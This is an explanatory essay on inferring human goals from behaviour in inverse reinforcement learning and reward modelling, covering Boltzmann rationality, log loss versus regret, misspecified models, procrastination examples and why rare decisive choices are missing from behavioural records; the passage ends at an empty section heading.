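# Rare, decisive choices and the limits of inferring human goals from behaviour

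## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and what makes a choice decisive

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often try to infer what a person wants from what that person does. They write down a possible goal, predict the behaviour that would follow from it, and keep the goal whose predictions best match the observed behaviour. In an essay on the pitfalls of this approach, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict almost every day correctly, but it will be wrong about day 100, which explains why the person did the task on the other 99.

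That error matters because people usually infer goals to use them in new situations, rather than to predict more dull days. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how people would buy and trade cars under other taxes. If the estimates are wrong in a way that never showed under the old tax, the forecast for the new one will contain the same mistake.

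### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a simplified model of someone making a series of decisions. At each moment the person is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. For a driver, the state might be the car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic, and the actions might be to brake, steer or carry on. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to how well taking action $a$ in state $s$ serves the person's goals.

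Reward alone makes no sense of the 99 days, since every one of them is unpleasant. Sense comes from the action value, which adds what an action brings now to what it makes possible later:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A day of dull work can have a negative reward but still have a high $Q$, because it is a step towards day 100.

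Someone who always took the action with the highest $Q$ would be perfectly predictable, and nobody is. The most common way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ represents how rational the person is. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the rule for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$.

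Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In their version, the person always picks the best option, but the choices look random because the observer can't see some of the person's reasons. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian version from AI research instead treats the randomness as error on the person's part. The probabilities have the same form in both versions, and it is impossible to tell from a record of choices alone which explanation is true. Each version is a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals lead to their actions, including their mistakes.

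### Running the rule backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the actions and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later researchers dropped the demand that the behaviour be optimal and put a noisy rule such as Boltzmann's in its place. The task then becomes a search for the reward, with parameters $\theta$, that makes the observed actions most likely:

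$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Suppose a commuter takes the quiet road on eight mornings out of ten and the fast road on the other two. With $\beta$ fixed at 1 and each morning treated as a separate choice, the rule gives the quiet road a probability of 73% each morning if it is worth one unit more to her than the fast road, and 27% if it is worth one unit less. Her ten choices are about 400 times as probable under the first reward as under the second. The best fit is a gap of 1.39 units, which gives the quiet road a probability of 80%, matching how often she took it.

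We cannot determine the size of that gap from her choices alone, because a gap of 1.39 with $\beta = 1$ gives the same probabilities as a gap of 0.69 with $\beta = 2$. We also cannot tell how much she values either road in absolute terms, because the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their $Q$ values.

Over many steps the ambiguity gets worse. Rawat and Rust point out that an agent with the trivial reward $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$ always reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. This sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the 99-day example, it treats the dull work as rewarding in itself, and it fits day 100 as well. It fails only when circumstances change. If the goal on day 100 were called off and the person were told in advance, the trivial reward would still predict 99 days of work.

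### Learning from comparisons

Developers of AI systems often ask people to compare two outputs instead of recording what they do. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)}$$

Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann rule also applies to comparisons. A person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from everything they could have done, while a person making a comparison chooses between only two options. As in the commuter example, an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen.

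A reward model is a network trained on such comparisons to score the outputs of an AI system. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter here too, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. Developers then use the scores to select answers, or to train a language model towards answers that score highly. The latter is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent AI research.

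The formula assumes that one score per answer can account for every comparison, but people's preferences may not fit that assumption. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the set of scores closest to the real preferences, where closeness is averaged over pairs and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. A pair that makes up a millionth of the comparisons gets a millionth of the weight, however much depends on it.

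### Measuring whether the inference worked

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person took the model's most probable action. A model that always predicts the quiet road is 80% accurate on the commuter's ten mornings.

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe the problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, most reward inference minimises log loss, which is the same as maximising the likelihood above. For the commuter, a gap of one unit in favour of the quiet road gives a log loss of 0.51, and the best-fitting gap gives 0.50. Both have the same accuracy. A gap of one unit in favour of the other road gives 1.11.

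Regret is the value lost by acting on a learned goal instead of the true one. If a navigation app sends the commuter down a road worth 4 to her when one worth 10 was open, the regret is 6. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, write it as $J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)$, where $J_1$ is a policy's expected total reward under the true reward function, and the learned reward function ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Accuracy and log loss are averages over the situations in a data set, but regret depends on the situations that arise once somebody acts on the learned goal, which can differ from those in the data set. Skalse and colleagues argue that a test set is not enough to check a reward function, because good results hold only for the kind of data in the test, and optimising the reward moves the system away from that data.

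A model is misspecified when its possible explanations don't include the process that produced the data. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people know everything relevant can't explain the trip by her not knowing the café was closed, so it infers that she wanted a walk. The Boltzmann rule also omits systematic biases, including short-sightedness and over-optimism, according to Hong and colleagues. Misspecification can make a false reward fit the data better than the true one, whereas the ambiguity of the trivial reward leaves the true reward tied with false ones.

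### Critical states and decisive choices

In most situations it hardly matters what a person does next. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, built a definition on this fact. A critical state is one in which the best action is much better than an average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $t$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Their example is a car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it can speed up a little, slow down a little or hold its speed, and the trip ends the same way. Say the three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8; the gap between best and average is then 0.1. Now the vehicle in front slams on its brakes. Braking is still worth 10, but holding speed is worth −90 and speeding up −100, and the gap is 70.

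Huang and colleagues also give a version that needs only the policy. Under this version, a state is critical if the policy's choice there is far from random, meaning its entropy is below a threshold. They found the version based on values more reliable in practice. The policy version looks even weaker for people, because habit can make behaviour uniform where nothing is at stake, so it would flag choices such as which shoe a person puts on first.

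The value version has its own problem, because $Q$ depends on the reward. In user studies, Huang and colleagues showed people robots' critical states, identified using the robots' own learned values. A car that had never learned to stop at red lights could therefore leave them off the list. Whether day 100 is critical also depends on the reward. If the person enjoys boring tasks, they lose very little by missing that day, but if they care about the goal, missing it wastes the other 99. An observer who is wrong about the goal will therefore also tend to look for critical states in the wrong places.

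A choice is decisive when the person seldom faces it, when the best action is much better than an average one by the person's true goals, and when rival accounts of those goals predict different actions. All three conditions are matters of degree. For example, a woman who works late most evenings might want to rise in her profession or to provide for her family, and both accounts predict the late evenings equally well. If she is then offered a much better post in a city to which her family can't move, the two accounts predict different choices.

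A choice is decisive only if rival accounts of a person's goals predict different actions. When the car ahead brakes suddenly on the highway, the driver behind it is in a critical state, and for many drivers a rare one. But drivers who care about arriving early, comfort or safety will all brake, so an observer learns almost nothing about which goal a driver has. How rare a choice is depends on the person making it. Most families decide about life support once, if ever, while an intensive-care doctor may face the question every week.

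### Three meanings of "the tail"

Discussions of such errors often place them "in the tail", which can mean rare situations, high stakes, or extreme scores given by a model. Any one of these can easily occur without the others.

How rare a situation is doesn't determine how much is at stake in it. A driver may see a hot-air balloon land beside an empty road only once in her life, yet it makes no difference whether she holds her speed or slows a little. A red light is a critical state, but a city driver meets dozens in a day.

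An answer can have an extreme score even when the prompt is common and the stakes are low. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this winner's rank $u$ among all the answers the system might give, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as N grows. With N = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%, although on average only 1% of the answers drawn do. This can happen with a school maths problem that thousands of pupils ask about, where nothing important depends on the answer.

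A question that comes up once in a lifetime, and on which a great deal depends, can receive ordinary scores for all its answers, including the harmful ones. A tester who inspects only the highest scores would miss it. Collecting unusual situations without checking what depends on them would also turn up many in which little is at stake.

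## How a wrong account of a goal can predict better than the right one

Suppose an observer has two models of the person in the 99-day example. In the enjoyment model she likes boring tasks, and in the goal model she works for the sake of day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the enjoyment model will be right 99% of the time, so the goal model could score lower if it makes even minor mistakes about the other days.

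### The 99 days in numbers

Say the enjoyment model gives "work" a probability of 0.99 every day. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, this means that a day's work is worth 4.6 units more to her than a day off. Over the 100 days, the model's total log loss in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) is

$$-99\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01 \approx 0.99 + 4.61 = 5.60$$

Most of this loss comes from day 100. Assigning a higher probability to work would not help. A probability of 0.999, for example, would reduce the loss by 0.9 nats over the first 99 days but increase it by 2.3 nats on the last.

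Suppose the goal model gives probability $g$ to whatever she actually does each day, including day 100. Its total loss is $-100\ln g$, which is below 5.60 only if $g$ is above about 0.946. At 0.94, the goal model would rate the correct action most likely on all 100 days, including the one that matters, and still have the higher loss, at 6.19 nats compared with 5.60.

Accuracy ignores confidence and counts every wrong prediction as a full error. The enjoyment model makes one error in 100 days, so the goal model is more accurate only if it makes none. Suppose the person gets ahead of schedule, and the goal model predicts that she will take days 40 and 80 off, but she works on both. The goal model is then 98% accurate, compared with 99% for the enjoyment model. If it gave work a 5% chance on those two days, and gave 99% to what she did on each of the others, it also does worse on log loss, by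 6.98 to 5.60. (With a 10% chance on those two days, the models would almost tie.) The goal model's mistake about how she paces herself has harmed its predictions more than the enjoyment model's mistake about why she works at all.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study this trade-off in general. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so the two rank models in the same order. For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its prediction the same probability $c$, the log loss is

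$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A more accurate model can score worse than a less accurate one if its predictions are less confident. For example, the goal model, with accuracy $a = 1$ and confidence $c = 0.94$, scores worse than the enjoyment model, for which both numbers are 0.99.

### Why longer plans make it worse

If one choice in $n$ is decisive, the enjoyment model does best by giving work a probability of $1 - 1/n$. Its log loss per choice is then about $(1 + \ln n)/n$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows. The goal model predicts better only if its own loss is lower than this.

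| Choices in the plan, one of them decisive | Accuracy of the enjoyment model | Its log loss per choice | Probability the goal model must give each actual choice to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.325 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.056 | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0079 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.0010 | 99.9% |

A forty-year career is roughly ten thousand working days. No model of a person, even one that has her ambitions exactly right, comes close to assigning 99.9% probability to what she does on each of those days.

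Over a plan of $n$ days, the enjoyment model loses about $1 + \ln n$ nats in total, which is 5.6 for 100 days and only 7.9 for 1,000. The goal model's small errors add up day after day, at 0.02 nats a day if it gives each actual choice a probability of 98%. Over 100 days it loses only 2.0 nats, so it predicts much better than the enjoyment model, but it predicts worse once the plan is longer than about 340 days. This comparison assumes that the record includes the decisive choice, which it often doesn't.

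Something very similar to the 99-day example happens in neural networks. Veličković and colleagues studied how Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, copy strings of bits, such as 99 zeros followed by a one. If a Transformer copies a long string of zeros correctly and confidently, changing the last zero to a one barely affects its output, so it gets the changed string wrong. As the strings get longer, the average log loss on the wrongly copied string approaches the loss on the correctly copied one. They proved this for a wide class of Transformers and observed it in a small one trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

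They also proved that if the loss on the correctly copied string goes to zero, the training signal from the other string vanishes too. Training on more strings of this kind would therefore do little to correct the error.

The enjoyment model might still be good enough to predict what she does under the same conditions. But Steinhardt and Evans note that if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the model would predict that she carries on with the boring task.

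### Why a good fit need not recover the goal

A person's goal is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that affects the data. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why misspecification is so troublesome for models with such variables. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data, fitting the model to enough data will generally find that setting. If none does, the model is misspecified, and fitting finds whichever setting best predicts the data at hand, which may change with different data.

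Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the truth is $y = x^2$, data spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ give a line with a slope of 1, and data between 9 and 10 give a slope of 19. A million more points from the same range would change neither slope. This differs from overfitting, in which a model has too little data and learns the noise.

In Steinhardt's example about goals, someone likes cold drinks on warm days, and an observer has no record of the temperature. Suppose she picks the cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 10% on cool ones, and half the days are warm. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the gap in value would be 2.2 units, in favour of the cold drink on warm days and against it on cool ones. Across all days, she picks it half the time, so the observer concludes that she doesn't care which drink she gets. Or the observer might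 attribute her choices to something that happened to vary with the temperature, such as the month. Steinhardt points out that calling a variable in the model "utility" does not make it her utility.

### Alice and the deadline

Steinhardt and Evans also show how a wrong assumption about someone's mistakes can distort the estimate of her goal. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, and waiting doesn't change it. Finishing brings a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to do the work. The observer knows how much working lowers her utility and wants to infer $R$, which represents how much she cares about the task.

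The "optimal" model assumes that Alice plans perfectly, apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. A perfect planner would do the task on day one or never, since delay only lowers its value. Under this model, every day of waiting is evidence that $R$ is less than the cost of the work. After six days, the model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring enough to do the task. An assistant that acted on this estimate might cancel it for her.

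The alternative model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its immediate value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the effect: someone takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. For Alice, suppose $k = 1$, $R = 2.5$ and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$ to her. Working tomorrow looks better, at $-1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33$, so she puts it off. The next day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. On the last day the only alternative is never doing it, which is worth 0, so she does the work. She cared about the task all along, and the discounting model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

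Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan work through a version of the example in their online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. With two days left, the optimal model gives Alice a 0.5% chance of doing the work at the last minute, while the discounting model gives her about 20%. When she does it, the optimal model's log loss on that choice is 5.3 nats and the discounting model's is 1.6.

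The optimal model then has to account for eight days of waiting followed by work on the last day. Take the book's penalty of 0.1 per day of delay, and suppose $R = 2$ and $\beta = 10$. The chance of waiting on any one day is at most 27%, so the chance of eight waits in a row is less than 3 in 100,000. If $R = 0.5$, the waiting is easy to explain, but the work on the last day is almost impossible. Extreme noise is a better explanation. At $\beta = 0.1$ her choices are close to coin tosses, so this sequence of nine has a chance of about 1 in 500, almost regardless of $R$. The estimate of $R$ therefore returns to roughly what it was before she did anything. Under the discounting model, the estimate of $R$ is much higher and the estimate of the noise hardly changes.

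The direction of the error isn't always obvious either. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who finishes a paper late. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An assumption of random noise gives no reason to choose between these explanations, but knowing that people usually underestimate how long things take favours the first.

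The discounting model may still be wrong about Alice, because waiting can also be sensible. If the effort of a task varies from day to day, someone may hold out for an easier day and run into the deadline. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, the record fits a person with any degree of bias towards the present, or with none. Some distribution of daily costs and benefits would always produce the same record, whether the person foresees her own bias perfectly or not at all.

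In another simulation, a person with no such bias has five days to do a task. The analyst knows her exact chance of finishing on each day and the mean and spread of her daily payoffs, but has to guess the shape of their distribution. Bias is measured on a scale where 1 means none and lower numbers mean more. The analyst estimates 0.82 when assuming a bell curve, and 0.76 when assuming a logistic curve, which matches the Boltzmann rule when there are two options. The true model has a log loss of 1.59186 and the bell-curve model 1.59187, so the analyst would need roughly 100,000 completed tasks before the true model's total log loss was one nat lower. In a variant where the person was biased, adding more days eventually moved the estimates further from the true value.

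Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, similarly find that real behaviour fits several mechanisms besides inconsistent discounting. The Alice example therefore gives good reason to distrust the optimal model, but much weaker reason to trust any particular replacement.

### Whether the right goal wins on the details

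Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument. The 99-day example records only whether the person works, but a real observer would also see how she works. Someone studying for an exam will study what it covers. A correct account of her goal should predict such details better than the idea that she simply enjoys studying, so it should have the lower log loss after all.

A little detail would be enough for the goal model to predict better. Suppose she chooses one of four chapters to study each day. The enjoyment model gives each chapter 25%, while the goal model uses the exam syllabus to give the one she picks 50%. The goal model then gains 0.69 nats a day, or 69 over the 99 days, which is about twelve times the enjoyment model's entire loss in the original example.

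However, a model can learn the details without learning the goal. If the student takes the chapters in order, the rule that chapter 4 follows chapter 3 predicts her choice at least as well as the syllabus does. An observer can add that rule to a model that assumes she studies for enjoyment, and still be wrong about why she studies.

Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but reply with a case from the history of language modelling. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. Linguists, however, hold that sentences have a tree structure, in which phrases sit inside other phrases. In "the dogs that chased the postman were tired", for example, "were" agrees with "dogs", although "postman" is nearer. According to Steinhardt and Evans, the models with the best log loss nevertheless treated language as a chain, and those built on trees did worse or at least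 were never widely adopted. They suggest that trees help only in uncommon sentences, with long or nested dependencies, which have little effect on the average loss.

Early results favoured tree-based models more than this suggests. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that two tree-based models cut perplexity by 11% and 24% compared with a trigram model, which uses the previous two words. In *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling*, a trigram model has a perplexity of 167, compared with 158 and 154 for two versions of a tree-based model. But simple methods could improve prediction as much. A cache model, for example, uses no grammar and raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that adding a tree-based model to a 160-word cache lowered perplexity by a further 8.8%.

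Results with neural networks are mixed. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) found that training a network on trees as well as words lowered its perplexity on two test sets. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025), every tree-based model did worse on whole documents than plain versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Does Traversal Order Matter?* (2026) reports a perplexity of 21.90 for a text-only model and between 21.40 and 33.18 for twelve tree-based models, only two of which did better than the text-only one. These results show that building in the right structure doesn't guarantee a better average score, which is all Steinhardt and Evans's reply requires.

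Later language models also give the objection some support. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) found that networks trained on more text had better perplexity and handled grammar better, including networks that had no trees. By analogy, a model trained on enough behaviour might pick up people's goals without anyone building them in. But the same work found that networks trained on the same amount of text, with very similar perplexity, differed "dramatically" on the grammar tests, so no one could have told from perplexity alone which network had learned more grammar.

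Researchers could test the networks' grammar because linguists know which sentences are correct. The analogy with human goals is limited in this important respect, because nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about what a person wants.

### When even perfect prediction is not enough

The problems described so far arise because models predict imperfectly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Steinhardt and Evans credit with many similar points, asked what would happen if prediction were perfect. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even though the table includes every decisive choice.

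Suppose a weak chess player walks into a certain trap whenever it appears and loses a knight. She may want to win and not see the trap, or she may want to lose her knight in exactly those positions. Both accounts can assign the same probability to every move she might make, so they have the same log loss on any data. But a coach would warn her about the trap only if he accepted the first account.

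Christiano argues that the usual principle, "more accurate models are better", does not help here. A perfectly accurate model of the player reproduces her blunders along with her good moves. To help her play better, a system needs an account of which moves are mistakes, and better predictions will not supply one. He also doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be easier than describing their behaviour completely.

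Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available. He may be in denial about the harm, or convinced he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, yet it may be false. They conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random situations of this kind.

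It is still possible to infer goals. Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, on the premise that such choices better reflect their values. They say it remains hard to turn this idea into a workable algorithm.

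People draw on what they know about human weakness when they judge one another's goals. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants the route of someone who had previously favoured a vegetarian café but this time passed a donut shop on the way there and went into the shop. The participants rated temptation as a better explanation than a preference for donuts. The researchers then gave their own model three trips by one person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model that allowed for discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. That figure rises if the researchers start with a lower probability that people act very randomly, and three trips can do little to test that assumption.

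## Why decisive choices are missing from records of behaviour

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the observer has a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Real observers know only what the person did in situations that arose while somebody was keeping a record. Decisive choices are often missing from such records for several reasons, and what an observer can conclude from the gap depends on which of them caused it.

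### Rarity

Suppose a person meets a certain choice on one occasion in 10,000, and an observer records 1,000 occasions. If every occasion has the same independent chance of being the rare one, the probability that the record misses it is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

so about nine records in ten will contain no example of the choice.

An observer who sees no example can still put a limit on how often the choice comes up. If its true rate is $p$, then $n$ occasions pass without it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

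$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in $n$ trials, a 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. At any higher rate, the choice would have turned up at least once in more than 95% of records of $n$ occasions. After 1,000 occasions without the choice, the bound is about 1 in 333, thirty times the true rate in this example. The observer would need about 30,000 occasions for a 95% chance of seeing the choice at least once.

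Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it, although it can overstate how often an unobserved side effect occurs.

The rule works less well for a person's life than for a drug trial, because the occasions in a life are rarely independent. A thousand working days in the same job and the same town are more like one long occasion than a thousand separate ones, so the true bound is looser than $3/n$. The rule also bounds only how often the choice comes up, not what the person would do when it does.

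Ordinary behaviour may not fill that gap. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that an observer who wants to find every reward function that fits an expert's behaviour needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the observer can ask what the expert would do in any state, and even if rewards follow a simple linear pattern. Researchers can make rare events common in a simulator, but not in a record of someone's past behaviour.

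### Avoidance

People also try to prevent some choices from arising. Suppose one homeowner dreads losing her house and keeps a year's expenses in the bank, while another would not much mind moving and saves nothing. Each month, the careful owner has a 1 in 5,000 chance of having to choose between the mortgage and other bills, and the careless owner has a 1 in 50 chance. Over ten years, the careless owner has a 91% chance of facing the choice at least once, and the careful owner about 2%.

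If an observer pools the records of many such households, half of them careful, about 99% of the recorded choices will come from people who did not much mind losing their homes. The observer will conclude that people in general don't much mind. Recording ten times as many households would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Here, the more someone dreads an outcome and the better she is at preventing it, the less evidence of her dread will appear in the choices she makes when it threatens.

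Her precautions are visible in the record because she puts money aside every month, but someone saving for a bigger house, or someone who likes to watch the balance grow, would do the same. These explanations differ from the true one mainly in what they predict she would do if the money ran out, and she has managed to avoid that choice.

### Recording

A choice can also go unrecorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a trial with no recorded harms ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to records of behaviour.

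Steinhardt and Evans point out that most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many people, because internet services log what their users do but seldom follow one person for years. Economists distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with polls from the 2016 US election. If Hillary Clinton's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her from Donald Trump, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Polls that sample different people each time can't show which happened.

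Long plans are very hard to infer when each person is observed only briefly. Suppose 10,000 students each study for 99 days and sit an exam on day 100, and an observer sees one random day from each. The data will contain about 9,900 days of study and 100 exams, but no student will appear both studying and sitting an exam. A population in which 99% of people study every day and the other 1% do nothing but sit exams would produce the same data. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that details such as age could help separate people at different stages of one plan from people with different plans, but they are unsure whether this would be enough.

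Some companies hold long records of individuals, but these mostly cover what people do online. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days. A log would probably capture the reading, but it would be much less likely to capture the student's exam, or the internship the student won by doing well in it. Emails might mention the exam and the internship, but the log would still contain far more about the studying than about its results.

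Omitting day 100 from the log can also reverse the comparison between the two models of the 99-day worker. Over all 100 days, a goal model that assigns 99% probability to what she does each day has a lower log loss than the enjoyment model. But if the log omits day 100, the enjoyment model can assign work a probability arbitrarily close to 100%, so no model can beat it.

### One-off choices

Some choices are recorded, but only once per person. A farmer who sells the land his family has worked for generations may have wanted to sell, or he may have made a mistake he will regret.

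Suppose selling was worth either one unit more to the farmer than keeping the farm or one unit less. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the sale is 2.7 times as probable in the first case as in the second. An observer who starts with even odds on the two cases would still think, after the sale, that there was a 27% chance the farmer sold against his own preference. For the commuter in the earlier example, ten mornings gave a ratio of about 400.

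Even the figure of 2.7 depends on knowing $\beta$, because the ratio is 1.1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 148 at $\beta = 5$. We can estimate how consistent the commuter is from her occasional trips on the fast road, but the farmer's single sale allows no such estimate. Maximum likelihood doesn't solve this, because a larger gap in value always fits a single choice better, which makes the best estimate an infinitely strong wish to sell.

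Pooling the choices of many farmers doesn't show what each one wanted. If 700 out of 1,000 sell, all 1,000 may have been torn, each with a 70% chance of selling. Or 700 may have been certain that they wanted to sell and 300 certain that they didn't. An adviser should treat a farmer very differently in the two cases. A farmer may also have been wrong about what the land was worth. Evans and colleagues note that once an observer allows for false beliefs and biases, a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. For some choices, the person takes no action at all, as when a patient is unconscious and others must decide.

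### Learning from what people leave undone

A gap in the record can itself be evidence. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglary there must at least be rare, but the same result from 10% of residents shows much less. Similarly, the fact that someone has never done something is informative if she had many chances to do it.

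*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies this idea to household robots. A robot is told to go to a door, and a vase is in the way. Nobody has told the robot to leave the vase intact. But someone has been living in the room, and the vase is still standing, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

Their method considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room. It then looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make this state most probable:

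$$p(s_0|\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past}|\theta)$$

Jeon and colleagues later showed that the state of the room can be treated more directly, as the person's choice among all the states she could have left it in.

Simple numbers show when the inference works. Let $q$ be the chance that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on any one trip across the room, and suppose that someone who did care never would. After $n$ trips, an intact vase is

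$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^n}$$

times as probable if she cares as if she doesn't. If the vase stands on the shortest route and $q$ is 60%, ten trips give a ratio of about 9,500. If it stands in a far corner and $q$ is 1%, they give a ratio of 1.1. For small $q$, the ratio reaches 20 when $nq$ is about 3, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

Shah and colleagues tested a vase of this second kind in a simulated room, placing it far from the person's route but directly on the robot's. Their method inferred that the person hardly cared about the vase, and the robot broke it. Two cruder methods kept the vase intact. One penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised making states unreachable. But both failed at other tasks. In one, the robot had to fetch a battery to keep a toy train running, and both methods penalised using the battery.

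The robot did avoid the far vase when the researchers withheld the person's starting point and had it consider every possible one, because some of the possible routes would have passed through the vase. The room was the same in both cases, and the only difference was whether the robot assumed she might have had occasion to avoid the far vase.

The method also requires knowing how the environment works, which features of it might matter, and how long the person has been there. The length of time can change the conclusion. The longer she has been there with the vase intact, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. But if she has picked only two apples in all that time, she probably doesn't care much about apples.

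Shah and colleagues also mention a preference that their method would miss altogether. People want the air to contain oxygen, but the oxygen is there in spite of what they do, so its presence isn't evidence that anyone has been trying to keep it there.

### Inferring rules from actions never taken

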